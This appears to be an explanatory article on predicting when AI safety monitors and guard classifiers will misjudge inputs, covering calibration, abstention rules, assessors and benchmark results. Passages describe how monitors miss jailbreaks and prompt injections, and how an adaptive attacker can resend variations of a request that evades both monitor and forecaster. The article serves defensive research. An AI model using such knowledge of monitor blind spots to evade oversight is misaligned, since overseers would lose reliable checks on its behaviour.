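# Can a safety monitor's reliability on a given input be predicted before running it?

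## What it means to predict a monitor's failure

A safety monitor is a classifier or language model that gives a verdict of safe or unsafe on an AI system's input, output or planned action. Companies run monitors beside chatbots and software agents to stop harmful requests and results, and every monitor gets some verdicts wrong. A forecaster is a second predictor, usually one that needs less compute, that estimates how likely the monitor is to be wrong on a particular input. Predicting a classifier's errors is an old problem in statistics and machine learning. But some of the people whose messages a safety monitor screens want it to fail, a difficulty that much of the earlier work could leave aside.

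### A monitor and its two errors

Anthropic guards its 2026 model Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests for protected biology tasks and the model's replies for harmful content. When a classifier flags a biology question, the system blocks the request and sends it to a less capable model. The block is a false alarm if the question was harmless, such as a student asking how a virus enters a cell. A miss occurs when someone with harmful intentions finds a wording that the classifier passes.

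An operator can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the requests it wants to stop. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider margin than its earlier models, reasoning that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. But changing the margin only changes the mix of errors, and the operator still does not know which verdicts are wrong.

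Monitors can fail often. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, ran three openly available monitors over 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals), prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and harmless text. Averaged over the datasets, Granite Guardian 3.1 2B missed 59% of what it should have caught, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B 49% and Qwen3Guard 8B 46%, with false alarms on 6 to 10% of the harmless items. The datasets are weighted heavily towards attacks, so these rates are a poor guide to how the monitors perform on everyday chat.

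### Why an operator would want a forecast

The most obvious reason to predict a monitor's failure is to save money. A large monitor that reasons at length is more accurate than a small classifier but far more expensive, and a good forecast would let an operator use the large one only for inputs on which the small one is likely to fail.

Human reviewers are even scarcer. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) treats content moderation as a choice, made billions of times a day, between trusting a language model's verdict and sending the item to a person. In its experiments, a human review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected error, so even if the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 64%. When one miss could be catastrophic, the same calculation puts the threshold close to zero. The operator then needs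 a forecaster that can tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk, which is much harder to build.

Some operators cannot check a monitor's verdicts because their privacy terms forbid staff to read customers' traffic, so nobody can label it and count the mistakes. Faulkner and colleagues write for these services. A forecaster trained on other, readable data is then one of the few sources of evidence about individual verdicts. Another reason to predict failures is that a known weakness allows a safe fallback. For this reason, engineers in aviation and nuclear power prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but without warning, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

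### What a forecast may look at

Forecasts differ in how much of the monitor's work has already happened when they arrive.

A pre-run forecast uses only the input's text and whatever the operator knows about its origin, before any part of the monitor has run on it. The forecaster may have learned from the monitor's record on other inputs. Forecasting takes one run of the forecaster and can make running the monitor unnecessary. Research on software agents calls this "run-blind" prediction. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one such predictor, which uses only the text of a reported software issue and the name of the code repository.

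A mid-run forecast uses a model's internal state after the model has read the input but before it has answered. It requires access to the model's activations and enough compute to process the full input. A post-run forecast can use all available information, including the monitor's verdict, score and final internal state. Because the monitor has already run, this forecast can only save the resources needed for later checks, such as a second, stronger monitor or human review.

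Question answering gives the clearest example of how much waiting improves a forecast. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error forecast than a randomly chosen correct answer; guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained small networks to predict whether the language model Qwen3-8B would be right. The forecaster that read the model's state at the end of the question reached an AUROC of 0.785 on mathematics and 0.650 on factual questions. The one that read it after the answer reached 0.884 and 0.725. The early forecast took 25 to 44 milliseconds, and the late one took about one to four minutes. The two forecasters also had different training targets, so the answer itself may account for only part of the gap in AUROC.

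A forecast made before a language model answers is uncertain partly because a model that samples its words at random can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *CALIBER* (2026) presents a method that trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Because of this randomness, the early estimate is of the model's success rate over repeated attempts, while the later one is of whether the particular answer is correct. If a monitor always returns the same verdict on the same input, its errors don't vary between runs, and a forecaster could in principle learn to predict all of them before the monitor runs.

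The time saved by a mid-run forecast carries over less well to monitors. If a monitor reasons for a minute before its verdict, the forecast saves that minute. But many monitors give a one-word verdict right after reading the input, so a mid-run forecast arrives at almost the same time as the verdict.

Much of the work that seems to predict a monitor's errors beforehand is post-run, meaning that it makes its estimate after the monitor has run. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, notes that researchers have "almost always" treated confidence as a property of a finished answer. Faulkner and colleagues' forecaster takes the monitor's verdict as one of its inputs. Bachar and colleagues use only signals from after the response and leave earlier ones to future work. Some of the terminology is also confusing. Ni and colleagues' "pre-generation" estimate and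 Kale's "pre-solution" estimate are mid-run forecasts, because both come from a model that has already read the whole question.

Knowing the monitor's verdict helps a forecaster a good deal. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, note that a safe verdict can be wrong only as a miss and an unsafe verdict only as a false alarm, so a forecaster that knows the verdict has only one kind of error to predict. In *CheXbreak* (2021), a study of ten models that read chest X-rays, a forecaster given only a few clinical details about the patient predicted the models' errors with an average AUROC of 0.595, and adding the model's own output raised it to 0.881. The gain may be smaller for a safety monitor, because the weaker forecaster in that study never saw the X-ray, while a pre-run forecaster for a safety monitor does see the text.

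### Scoring a forecaster

AUROC measures ranking only. It is indifferent to whether a forecast of 20% means that one verdict in five will be wrong. Calibration error, usually abbreviated ECE, covers that side. To compute it, one sorts the verdicts into bins by stated confidence, takes in each bin the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

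ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N the number in all.

A forecaster can have a perfect calibration error and an AUROC no better than chance. If a monitor is right 90% of the time and a forecaster gives every verdict a confidence of 90%, the forecaster's calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it doesn't help in choosing which verdicts to check. Faulkner and colleagues include a similar baseline that declares every verdict certainly correct. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which was right 69.3% of the time, this baseline has an AUROC of 0.5 and a calibration error of 0.307, which is the monitor's error rate. Their best trained forecaster for that monitor reached an AUROC of 0.781 with a calibration error of 0.206, so it ranked verdicts fairly well even though its stated confidence was off by about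 20 percentage points.

To act on a forecast, an operator picks a threshold and trusts the monitor's verdict only when its predicted risk of error is below that threshold. Otherwise the operator abstains, which means withholding the verdict and sending the input to a stronger monitor or a person. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the operator trusts the verdict, and selective risk is the error rate on that share. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the forecasts are informative, also lowers selective risk. The area under the curve of selective risk against coverage (AURC) summarizes this tradeoff, and lower is better. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) cautions that AURC also depends on the monitor's own accuracy. A low AURC may therefore reflect a good monitor with a mediocre forecaster.

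### A thousand verdicts

Suppose a monitor has given 1,000 verdicts, of which 100 are wrong. A forecaster marks a verdict as doubtful if its error forecast for that verdict is above the operator's threshold. It marks 60 of the wrong verdicts and 45 of the 900 right ones as doubtful.

| | Verdict wrong | Verdict right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubted | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Trusted | 40 | 855 | 895 |
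| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the operator abstains on the doubted verdicts, coverage is 89.5%. Of the 895 trusted verdicts, 40 are errors, so selective risk falls from 10% to 4.5%. A reviewer who checks the 105 doubted items finds 60 errors, compared with ten or eleven on average in a random sample of the same size.

The operator could also skip the reviewer and reverse every verdict the forecaster flagged. That corrects 60 verdicts but makes 45 correct ones wrong. Together with the 40 errors the forecaster missed, that leaves 85 errors, a small improvement on the original 100.

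Even that gain depends on how often the monitor errs. Suppose the same forecaster is paired with a better monitor, one with 100 errors in 2,000 verdicts, and again flags as likely wrong 60% of the wrong verdicts and 5% of the right ones. That is 60 wrong verdicts and 95 right ones. Flipping them all raises the number of errors from 100 to 135, while abstaining on them still lowers selective risk from 5% to about 2.2%. The AUROC is the same with either monitor, about 0.78 if ties count half. In the chest X-ray study, forecasters with an AUROC above 0.9 did not reliably improve the diagnoses when the researchers flipped the flagged ones, and the researchers' rule for when to flip requires that more than half of the flipped verdicts be wrong. Some forecasters for safety classifiers do flip verdicts, but flipping requires a much better forecaster than abstaining does.

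### Why a perfect forecaster would be a perfect monitor

Flipping works at all because a monitor's verdict has only two possible values. If the verdict is "safe" and it is wrong, the truth is "unsafe". Write the true label as y, the verdict as v and the error as e, each 0 or 1, with e = 1 when the verdict is wrong. Then

y = v if e = 0, and y = 1 − v if e = 1.

Anyone who has the verdict and a perfect error forecast therefore has the true label. The reverse holds too, since a perfect monitor run beside the ordinary one would expose each of its errors by disagreeing with it. So a perfect forecaster is as hard to build as a perfect monitor, and a proposal for a small, cheap model that foresees every mistake of a large one amounts to a proposal for solving the large one's task cheaply. (With more than two possible answers the identity fails, because knowing that an answer is wrong does not reveal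 the right one.)

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a related result about average accuracy. With labelled data from an old population and unlabelled data from a new one, one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new population only under assumptions strong enough to determine how labels depend on inputs there. Anyone who knows that dependence can already write down the best possible classifier for the new population.

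A forecaster can be useful without being perfect. If it gives a verdict a 30% chance of being wrong, that is no reason to flip the verdict, which is still more likely right than wrong, but it may be a good reason to call a reviewer. A forecaster can learn that the monitor makes more errors on messages in a rare dialect, or on questions at the border of a policy, without being able to judge any of those inputs itself. It has information about the label that the monitor failed to use only when it correctly puts the chance of error above one half.

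### Ordinary, shifted and adversarial inputs

All of these figures hold for some population of inputs, and a forecaster's worth depends on which population it meets.

Ordinary inputs resemble the training data. Sandoval and Topcu tested their forecasters on held-out items from the same two datasets that supplied the training examples, and got AUROCs of 0.936 to 0.961 with calibration errors of 0.011 to 0.014. Shifted inputs come from sources the training data didn't cover, such as a new group of users, another language, or a new type of attack. Faulkner and colleagues simulated this by holding out one whole dataset at a time, and none of their forecasters had an AUROC above 0.781 or a calibration error below 0.206. They also used different monitors, and their forecasters had no access to the monitor's internal state, so the shift explains only some of the difference.

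A shift can also make the monitor itself less reliable. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that the monitor Llama-Guard-3-8B missed 15% of a curated set of violations but 46% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Its false-alarm rate rose only from 9% to 10%, so an operator who watched only for complaints about blocked messages would not have noticed the extra misses.

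AgentDojo's injections are attacks, but in that test they count as shifted inputs because they are a fixed collection that nobody adjusted to defeat this monitor. An adaptive adversary knows the defence, including the forecaster, and chooses inputs to defeat it. Most of the evidence on forecasting does not cover adaptive adversaries. Rabanser and colleagues restrict their study to natural variation and accidental faults. Sandoval and Topcu use the word "attack" for a category of harm missing from their training data, and they state that their method does not assume an adversary.

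Among the thousand verdicts, the forecaster failed to flag 40 of the monitor's errors. In ordinary traffic, those errors are mixed with 855 correct verdicts that it also left unflagged, so selective risk is 4.5%. Suppose some of the 40 are misses. An attacker who finds one harmful request that the monitor passes and the forecaster does not flag can keep sending variations on it, and has no reason to send the other 855 items. On that stream of messages, selective risk is close to 100%, while the forecaster still predicts that the monitor's verdicts are correct.

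## Abstaining when confidence is low

The oldest way to forecast a classifier's errors is to use its own confidence. A monitor built on a language model answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that word can serve as its confidence. Selective prediction means abstaining when this confidence falls below a threshold. It needs no second model, but the forecast is available only after the monitor has run.

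Chow studied abstention in 1957 for machines that recognize printed characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a reviewer is always right and costs c_r per item, and that a wrong verdict costs c_e. If a verdict has probability p of being wrong, trusting it costs p × c_e on average, while a review costs c_r whatever the truth turns out to be. Trusting is at least as cheap when p × c_e ≤ c_r, so the rule is

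trust the verdict if p ≤ c_r / c_e.

If a review costs 1 and a miss costs 20, a safe verdict is worth reviewing when its chance of being a miss is above 1/20, or 5%. For 100 safe verdicts that each have a 4% chance of being a miss, trusting them all costs 80 on average, while reviewing them all costs 100. If the chance is 6%, trusting them costs 120 on average, so reviewing them is less expensive. The 64% threshold in Bachar and colleagues' moderation experiments follows from the same rule with a much lower error cost.

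A false alarm usually causes a smaller loss than a miss. If that loss is 4, and a review counts as a loss of 1, the limit for an unsafe verdict is 1/4, or 25%. The verdict determines which error is possible, and so which limit applies. The operator passes content that is less than 5% likely to be harmful, blocks content that is more than 75% likely to be harmful, and sends anything in between to the reviewer. A single limit of 5% for both verdicts would waste reviews on content that is 75 to 95% likely to be harmful. A single limit of 25% would be worse, since it would pass content with an expected loss of up to 5 to avoid a review with a loss of 1.

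When a false alarm carries a smaller penalty than a review, the policy with the lowest expected penalty reviews nothing. If the penalty for blocking a harmless message is only 0.5, that policy blocks every message with more than about a 2.4% chance of being harmful. This is the reasoning behind a wide safety margin. If a reviewer overlooks 30% of the monitor's misses, the 5% limit rises to about 7%, because a review no longer removes the whole risk.

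The discussion so far assumes that p is known, but in practice it is estimated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a safety monitor, this would mean one threshold for safe verdicts and another for unsafe verdicts, even if both kinds of error were equally bad.

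### The risk-coverage curve

Many operators cannot quantify the harm of a miss. They can instead set a maximum error rate for the verdicts they trust, then trust as many verdicts as that limit allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model, in contrast to Chow's cost-based model.

Let f be the monitor, κ(x) its confidence on input x, and θ the threshold. Write g(x) = 1 if κ(x) ≥ θ and g(x) = 0 otherwise. Then

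coverage: φ = E[g(x)]

selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) × g(x)] / φ

where y is the true label, ℓ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over the population of inputs. Lowering θ step by step from its highest value traces the risk-coverage curve. It ends at full coverage, where selective risk equals the monitor's ordinary error rate. If ℓ is 20 for a miss and 4 for a false alarm, the same formula gives the average cost of a trusted verdict.

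El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its current name and made this trade-off its main subject. They looked for algorithms that achieve an optimal or near-optimal trade-off curve when there is no noise, meaning that the input fully determines the label. Judgements of harm rarely meet that condition, and a monitor's developers usually start with an already trained neural network whose behaviour no theory describes well.

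### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method that takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a calibration set of m labelled examples, a target risk r* and a tolerated probability of failure δ. It returns a confidence threshold for which the true selective risk is within a computed bound with probability at least 1 − δ.

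The method sorts the calibration examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. Suppose n examples clear it and the classifier gets k of them wrong. The fraction k/n may be low by luck, so the method computes an upper bound b on the true error rate by solving

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n − j) = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors among n examples if the true error rate is b. If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to gain coverage; otherwise, it tries a higher one. The search takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, and dividing δ by that number makes all the bounds hold simultaneously.

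On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier was right 93.5% of the time. With a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, the method kept 78.6% of the test images and had an error rate of 0.92% on them. Coverage, the share of images kept, was much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a 2% target left only 21% of the images. The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but the method keeps fewer images when the score is poor.

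Very low target error rates require a lot of labelled data. If the classifier makes no errors on the n trusted examples, the upper bound on its error rate at 95% certainty for a single threshold is about 3/n. Certifying an error rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trusted examples without a mistake, and one in a million takes about 3 million.

The guarantee also applies to the combined rate of misses and false alarms. If one message in a hundred is harmful, a monitor that never abstains and declares every message safe has an error rate of 1%, so it meets a 1% target without catching any harmful messages. Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of the two errors to later work. An operator worried about misses would have to set the target on the share of harmful content that passes, and would need enough labelled harmful examples to measure it.

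For a safety monitor, the proof's most important assumption is that new inputs are drawn independently from the same population as the calibration set. A new kind of jailbreak violates this assumption, and so does an attacker who resends variations of one successful prompt. Other proofs give guarantees for arbitrary test inputs, under different conditions.

### The distance from a perfect ordering

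Two monitors with the same accuracy can have very different risk-coverage curves, depending on how well their confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. In a perfect ordering, every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one. A monitor with overall accuracy a would then make no errors on the trusted verdicts up to coverage a, and at any higher coverage c its accuracy would be a/c. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define the selective-classification gap as the difference between this ideal accuracy and the accuracy achieved at the same coverage. For the thousand verdicts with 100 errors, a perfect ordering would have left no errors among the 895 trusted verdicts. The forecaster left 40, so the gap at that coverage is 4.5 percentage points.

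They prove that the gap is at most the sum of contributions from five sources. The first is noise in the labels. If people applying the same policy disagree about a message, no confidence score can predict which label it will carry. The second is a model too weak for the task. The third is ranking error, where the score places wrong verdicts above right ones. The fourth is statistical noise from a finite test set, which shrinks with the square root of the set's size. The fifth combines imperfect training and distribution shift. The sources interact, since a stronger model often also ranks its errors better, so a measured gap doesn't divide neatly into five parts.

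Their experiments, mostly on images, support the list. The gap grew with noisier labels, smaller networks, and more severely corrupted test images. Of the scoring methods they compared, averaging five independently trained networks narrowed the gap the most, but it used about five times the compute.

One test for ranking error is whether a separate model, trained to predict the classifier's mistakes, does so better than the classifier's own confidence. If it does, the size of its advantage shows how much ranking error the confidence contains and how much a learned error estimator could gain. Otherwise, the confidence already orders the errors about as well as that model can. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that an adversary can also manipulate a model's confidence to hide errors while the model's accuracy stays high.

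### Safety-Flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured these quantities for content moderators. The benchmark draws 198 to 200 items from each of seven public datasets, and about half of the items are harmful. BeaverTails has pairs of prompts and answers across many types of harm, and XSTest mixes harmless prompts that look dangerous with unsafe ones. Ethics describes moral and immoral actions. WildGuard includes jailbreaks, Aegis covers a detailed list of safety categories, and ToxiChat tests offensive dialogue. ToxiGen tests statements about social groups, and these statements are often hateful without using a slur.

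Six small, open, general-purpose language models answered the same multiple-choice question about every item, with one letter for flagging it and another for leaving it alone. These models are much less capable than the best of late 2026. A model's confidence on an item is the probability it gave to the letter it chose, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two letters add up to one. The last two columns of the table give each model's error rate on all items and on the half it was most confident about.

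| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | AURC | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.048 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.082 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.096 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.137 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.246 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
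| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.300 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless content, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful content. Hu leaves Qwen2.5-32B out of the main ranking because its runs mixed numerical precisions. Among the other five models, average calibration error ranged from 0.127 to 0.368, but these averages combine very different results on harmful and harmless items. Llama's calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, so an operator with mostly harmless traffic would see an error much closer to 0.730.

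Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo have almost the same calibration error, but confidence is far more useful for finding Qwen's errors. Sending the less confident half of the items to a perfect reviewer catches about 84% of Qwen's errors and 62% of OLMo's, compared with 50% for a randomly chosen half. Reviewing only the least confident fifth lowers the error rate on the remaining items from 13.6% to 7.3% for Qwen and from 32.2% to 29.0% for OLMo.

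Part of the difference in AURC comes from accuracy. For a monitor with error rate r, a random ordering has an AURC of about r, and a perfect ordering has r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). Qwen2.5-32B's ordering is about 70% of the way from random to perfect, Llama's is 49% and OLMo's is 29%. Llama has the worst raw AURC in the table because it makes the most errors, but its confidence separates errors from correct answers better than OLMo's does.

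OLMo's confidence is also hard to compare across types of content. When Hu selected the most confident half of each dataset, instead of the most confident half of all the datasets combined, OLMo's error rate on the selected items fell from 24.7% to 19.3%. The single global threshold had evidently selected a disproportionate number of items from some datasets on which OLMo was confident and often wrong.

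The models also stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For every model, these scores were better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at ranking errors. For Gemma-2-9B, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than token probability (0.105 versus 0.168) but a worse AURC (0.097 versus 0.082). Agreement among five sampled answers was worse than stated confidence at ranking errors for five of the six models, and about equally good for OLMo.

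The same test, without the Ethics items, covered four dedicated guards, which are language models trained specifically for moderation. All four raised fewer false alarms than the average general model. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard did best overall, with 13.1% false alarms, 10.9% misses and an AURC of 0.069, though its training data overlap with one of the datasets.

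Half of the benchmark's items are harmful, far more than in ordinary traffic, which limits what an operator can conclude from these numbers. If 1% of messages were harmful, Gemma-2-9B's error rate at the same false-alarm and miss rates would be about 27%, nearly all of it false alarms. The results also depend on the wording of the question, so a threshold chosen under one prompt may be useless under another. When Hu swapped the letters for the two answers, OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions in Ethics to missing 2%, and its false alarms there rose from 3% to 73%.

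### Why temperature scaling leaves the ranking alone

All six general models were overconfident, and a simple correction removed most of the problem. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer before it turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by one number T, which the operator chooses to fit labelled data. With two answers only the difference between the logits matters. If d is the size of that difference, the confidence becomes

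1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. For example, raising T from 1 to 6 lowers the confidence of a verdict with d = 6 from 99.8% to 73.1%, and that of a verdict with d = 3 from 95.3% to 62.2%. The same answer still has the higher logit, so no verdict changes. Verdicts with a larger d also still have higher confidence, so the AUROC, the AURC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same.

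Hu fitted the temperature T on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half, repeating this 20 times. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with Gemma's falling from 0.169 to 0.037. An operator who reviews the least confident half of the items would review the same ones before and after temperature scaling.

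(With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can change the order a little, because the confidence then depends on several differences at once. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which two inputs trade places when T goes from 1 to 3, but they find that such swaps need finely matched logits and barely move the gap.)

The correction still matters for Chow's rule, which compares a probability with a ratio of costs. Without the correction, verdicts reported with 99% confidence but right only 80% of the time would wrongly pass a 5% error limit. After correction, very few verdicts may pass. Among the half of the items where Llama was most confident, 33% of its verdicts were still wrong, so most of that half would fail the 5% limit even with perfectly calibrated confidence.

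### Calibration of dedicated guards

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is an early survey of guard models, covering nine models and 12 datasets. On users' prompts, the average calibration error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. Many of the guards gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence. Calibration was worse on jailbreaks. On one set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9%, even though it scored 92.8% on F1, a measure that combines catching harm with avoiding false alarms.

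The survey also shows how much temperature scaling depends on the data used to fit it. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets, as an operator without labelled traffic might. WildGuard's average error on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. For MD-Judge, a guard that checks answers, the average rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The large reductions in Safety-Flag came from different models, which were also fitted and tested on the same mixture of datasets.

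Newer guards have not solved the problem. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. Most guards read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures whether it fills them in better when it assumes the text is safe or when it assumes the text is unsafe. The table shows seven of the 13 guards. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the true label), so confident mistakes raise it sharply. A guard that always answered 50% would score 0.69. PHTest consists of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

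| Guard | Average ECE | ECE on PHTest | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.075 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.238 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.070 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.235 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.258 | 0.654 | 0.63 |

Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of the 13 guards at ranking harmful content above harmless content, yet seven of the others had a lower average calibration error. Llama Guard 4's average calibration error is unremarkable, but its log loss is far worse than if it had always given a probability of 50%, so it makes some of its mistakes with extreme confidence. Comparisons between the two surveys need care. Llama Guard 3's calibration error on the same dataset, XSTest, was 13.9% in the 2024 survey and 7.7% in the 2026 one,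 so differences in how the teams ran the test must account for some of the apparent progress.

Lek and colleagues also showed the guards each prompt a tenth at a time. Conventional guards' estimated probability of harm often jumped from low to nearly 100% after one alarming fragment, even if the rest of the sentence made it harmless. Such jumps produce high-confidence errors. In a separate count of wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, Qwen3Guard had substantially more than LLaDA-Guard. An operator who reviews only verdicts below 90% confidence will miss all of these errors.

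## Forecasts from the input alone

A forecast made before a monitor runs usually relies on the monitor's record on other inputs, because its confidence on the new input is not yet available. If a monitor has often failed on short questions about weapons, its verdict on the next such question is doubtful, however confident it would be. A model that learns such patterns from another system's successes and failures is called an assessor.

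### How an assessor learns

To build an assessor for a safety monitor, an operator first collects messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The operator runs the monitor on each message, records whether its verdict was right, and converts the message into numbers called features. Some features are crude, such as the length of the message or whether it contains a digit. Others come from an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. The operator then fits a classifier that uses the features to estimate the probability that the monitor's verdict is wrong.

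Let x_i be message i, f(x_i) its features and e_i the outcome, which is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The classifier h has adjustable parameters φ, and training looks for the values that minimize

Σ ℓ(h_φ(f(x_i)), e_i),

where the loss ℓ, often log loss, grows as the forecast moves away from the outcome. For a new message x, the operator computes h_φ(f(x)) and does not run the monitor at all. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, set out this procedure for language models in general, with the assessor predicting success instead of error.

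The operator also has to test the assessor on messages it was not trained on. A random split can leak information if the data contain several versions of the same item. For a safety monitor, all rewordings of one jailbreak should therefore go together into either the training data or the test data.

### Rejecting before running

In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) carried out what they believed was the first study of assessors for language models. The language models had to tidy up spreadsheet data, for instance by rewriting dates in a single format. The study used past results from four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models, which had received between zero and ten worked examples before each question. The assessor was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. It described each piece of text by 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether the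 text contains an @ sign or starts with a digit.

The assessor had an AUROC of 0.916 on GPT-3's answers. GPT-3's own confidence did slightly better, at 0.929, but obtaining it requires running GPT-3. Each of the assessor's forecasts takes fewer than 1,500 comparisons between numbers, while the largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

The researchers then rejected the 5,340 questions on which the assessor gave GPT-3 less than a 1% chance of success. GPT-3 had failed on 5,114 of them, or 46% of all its failures, and had answered the other 226 correctly. The error rate on the remaining questions was 31%, down from 45%. The assessor was overconfident that GPT-3 would fail on the rejected questions, since GPT-3 answered 4.2% of them correctly.

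Part of this AUROC probably came from the number of worked examples in the prompt, which the assessor had access to. GPT-3 did much better with ten examples than with none, so the assessor could rank many answers correctly without estimating how difficult the particular date or name was.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of failure prediction for coding agents, describes a toy case in which half of all software issues are hard, and an agent fails on 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. A score that only separates hard issues from easy ones has an AUROC of 0.90 if ties count half, although it contains no information about why one attempt fails and another attempt at the same issue succeeds. According to the study, real agents behave largely like this.

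The toy case also suggests that after an alarm, the operator should send the input to a different monitor or to a person. Running the same system again would help little, because the agent would fail again on 90% of the hard issues.

### Hardness, ability and novelty

Assessors build on several older ideas from meta-learning, which includes learning from the records of other learning systems. One is instance hardness, which is high when many different classifiers get an item wrong. A message that nine out of ten monitors misjudge is probably hard for the next monitor too, although some items are hard for only one system.

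Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of whoever answers it. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the item and a determines how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. With a = 1 and an ability of 2, the chance of success is 73% on an item of difficulty 1 and 12% on an item of difficulty 4. The method estimates b from the answers that other test-takers gave to the same item. A message that has just arrived has no such answers, so the theory cannot give a forecast for it without some way of estimating difficulty from the text. An assessor fills this gap.

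Algorithm selection uses similar predictions to decide which of several programs should handle a problem, and routers for language models are a recent form of it. Other work deals with inputs unlike any in the record. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 method by Drapal and colleagues that combines meta-learning with novelty detection to reject inputs likely to cause a failure. The combination makes sense because an assessor has evidence only about inputs that resemble its training data. A novelty detector can flag unfamiliar inputs but cannot predict whether the system will get them wrong.

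### A new model and 100 questions

An assessor for one model goes out of date when the developer replaces the model, and building another in the same way requires running the new version on thousands of labelled inputs. *100 instances is all you need* tests a method that requires fewer runs of the new model, in which a single "generic" assessor learns from the records of many models. The assessor receives the features of a question and a list of the model's successes and failures on a fixed set of reference questions. To get forecasts for a new model, one runs it on the reference questions and gives the assessor the results.

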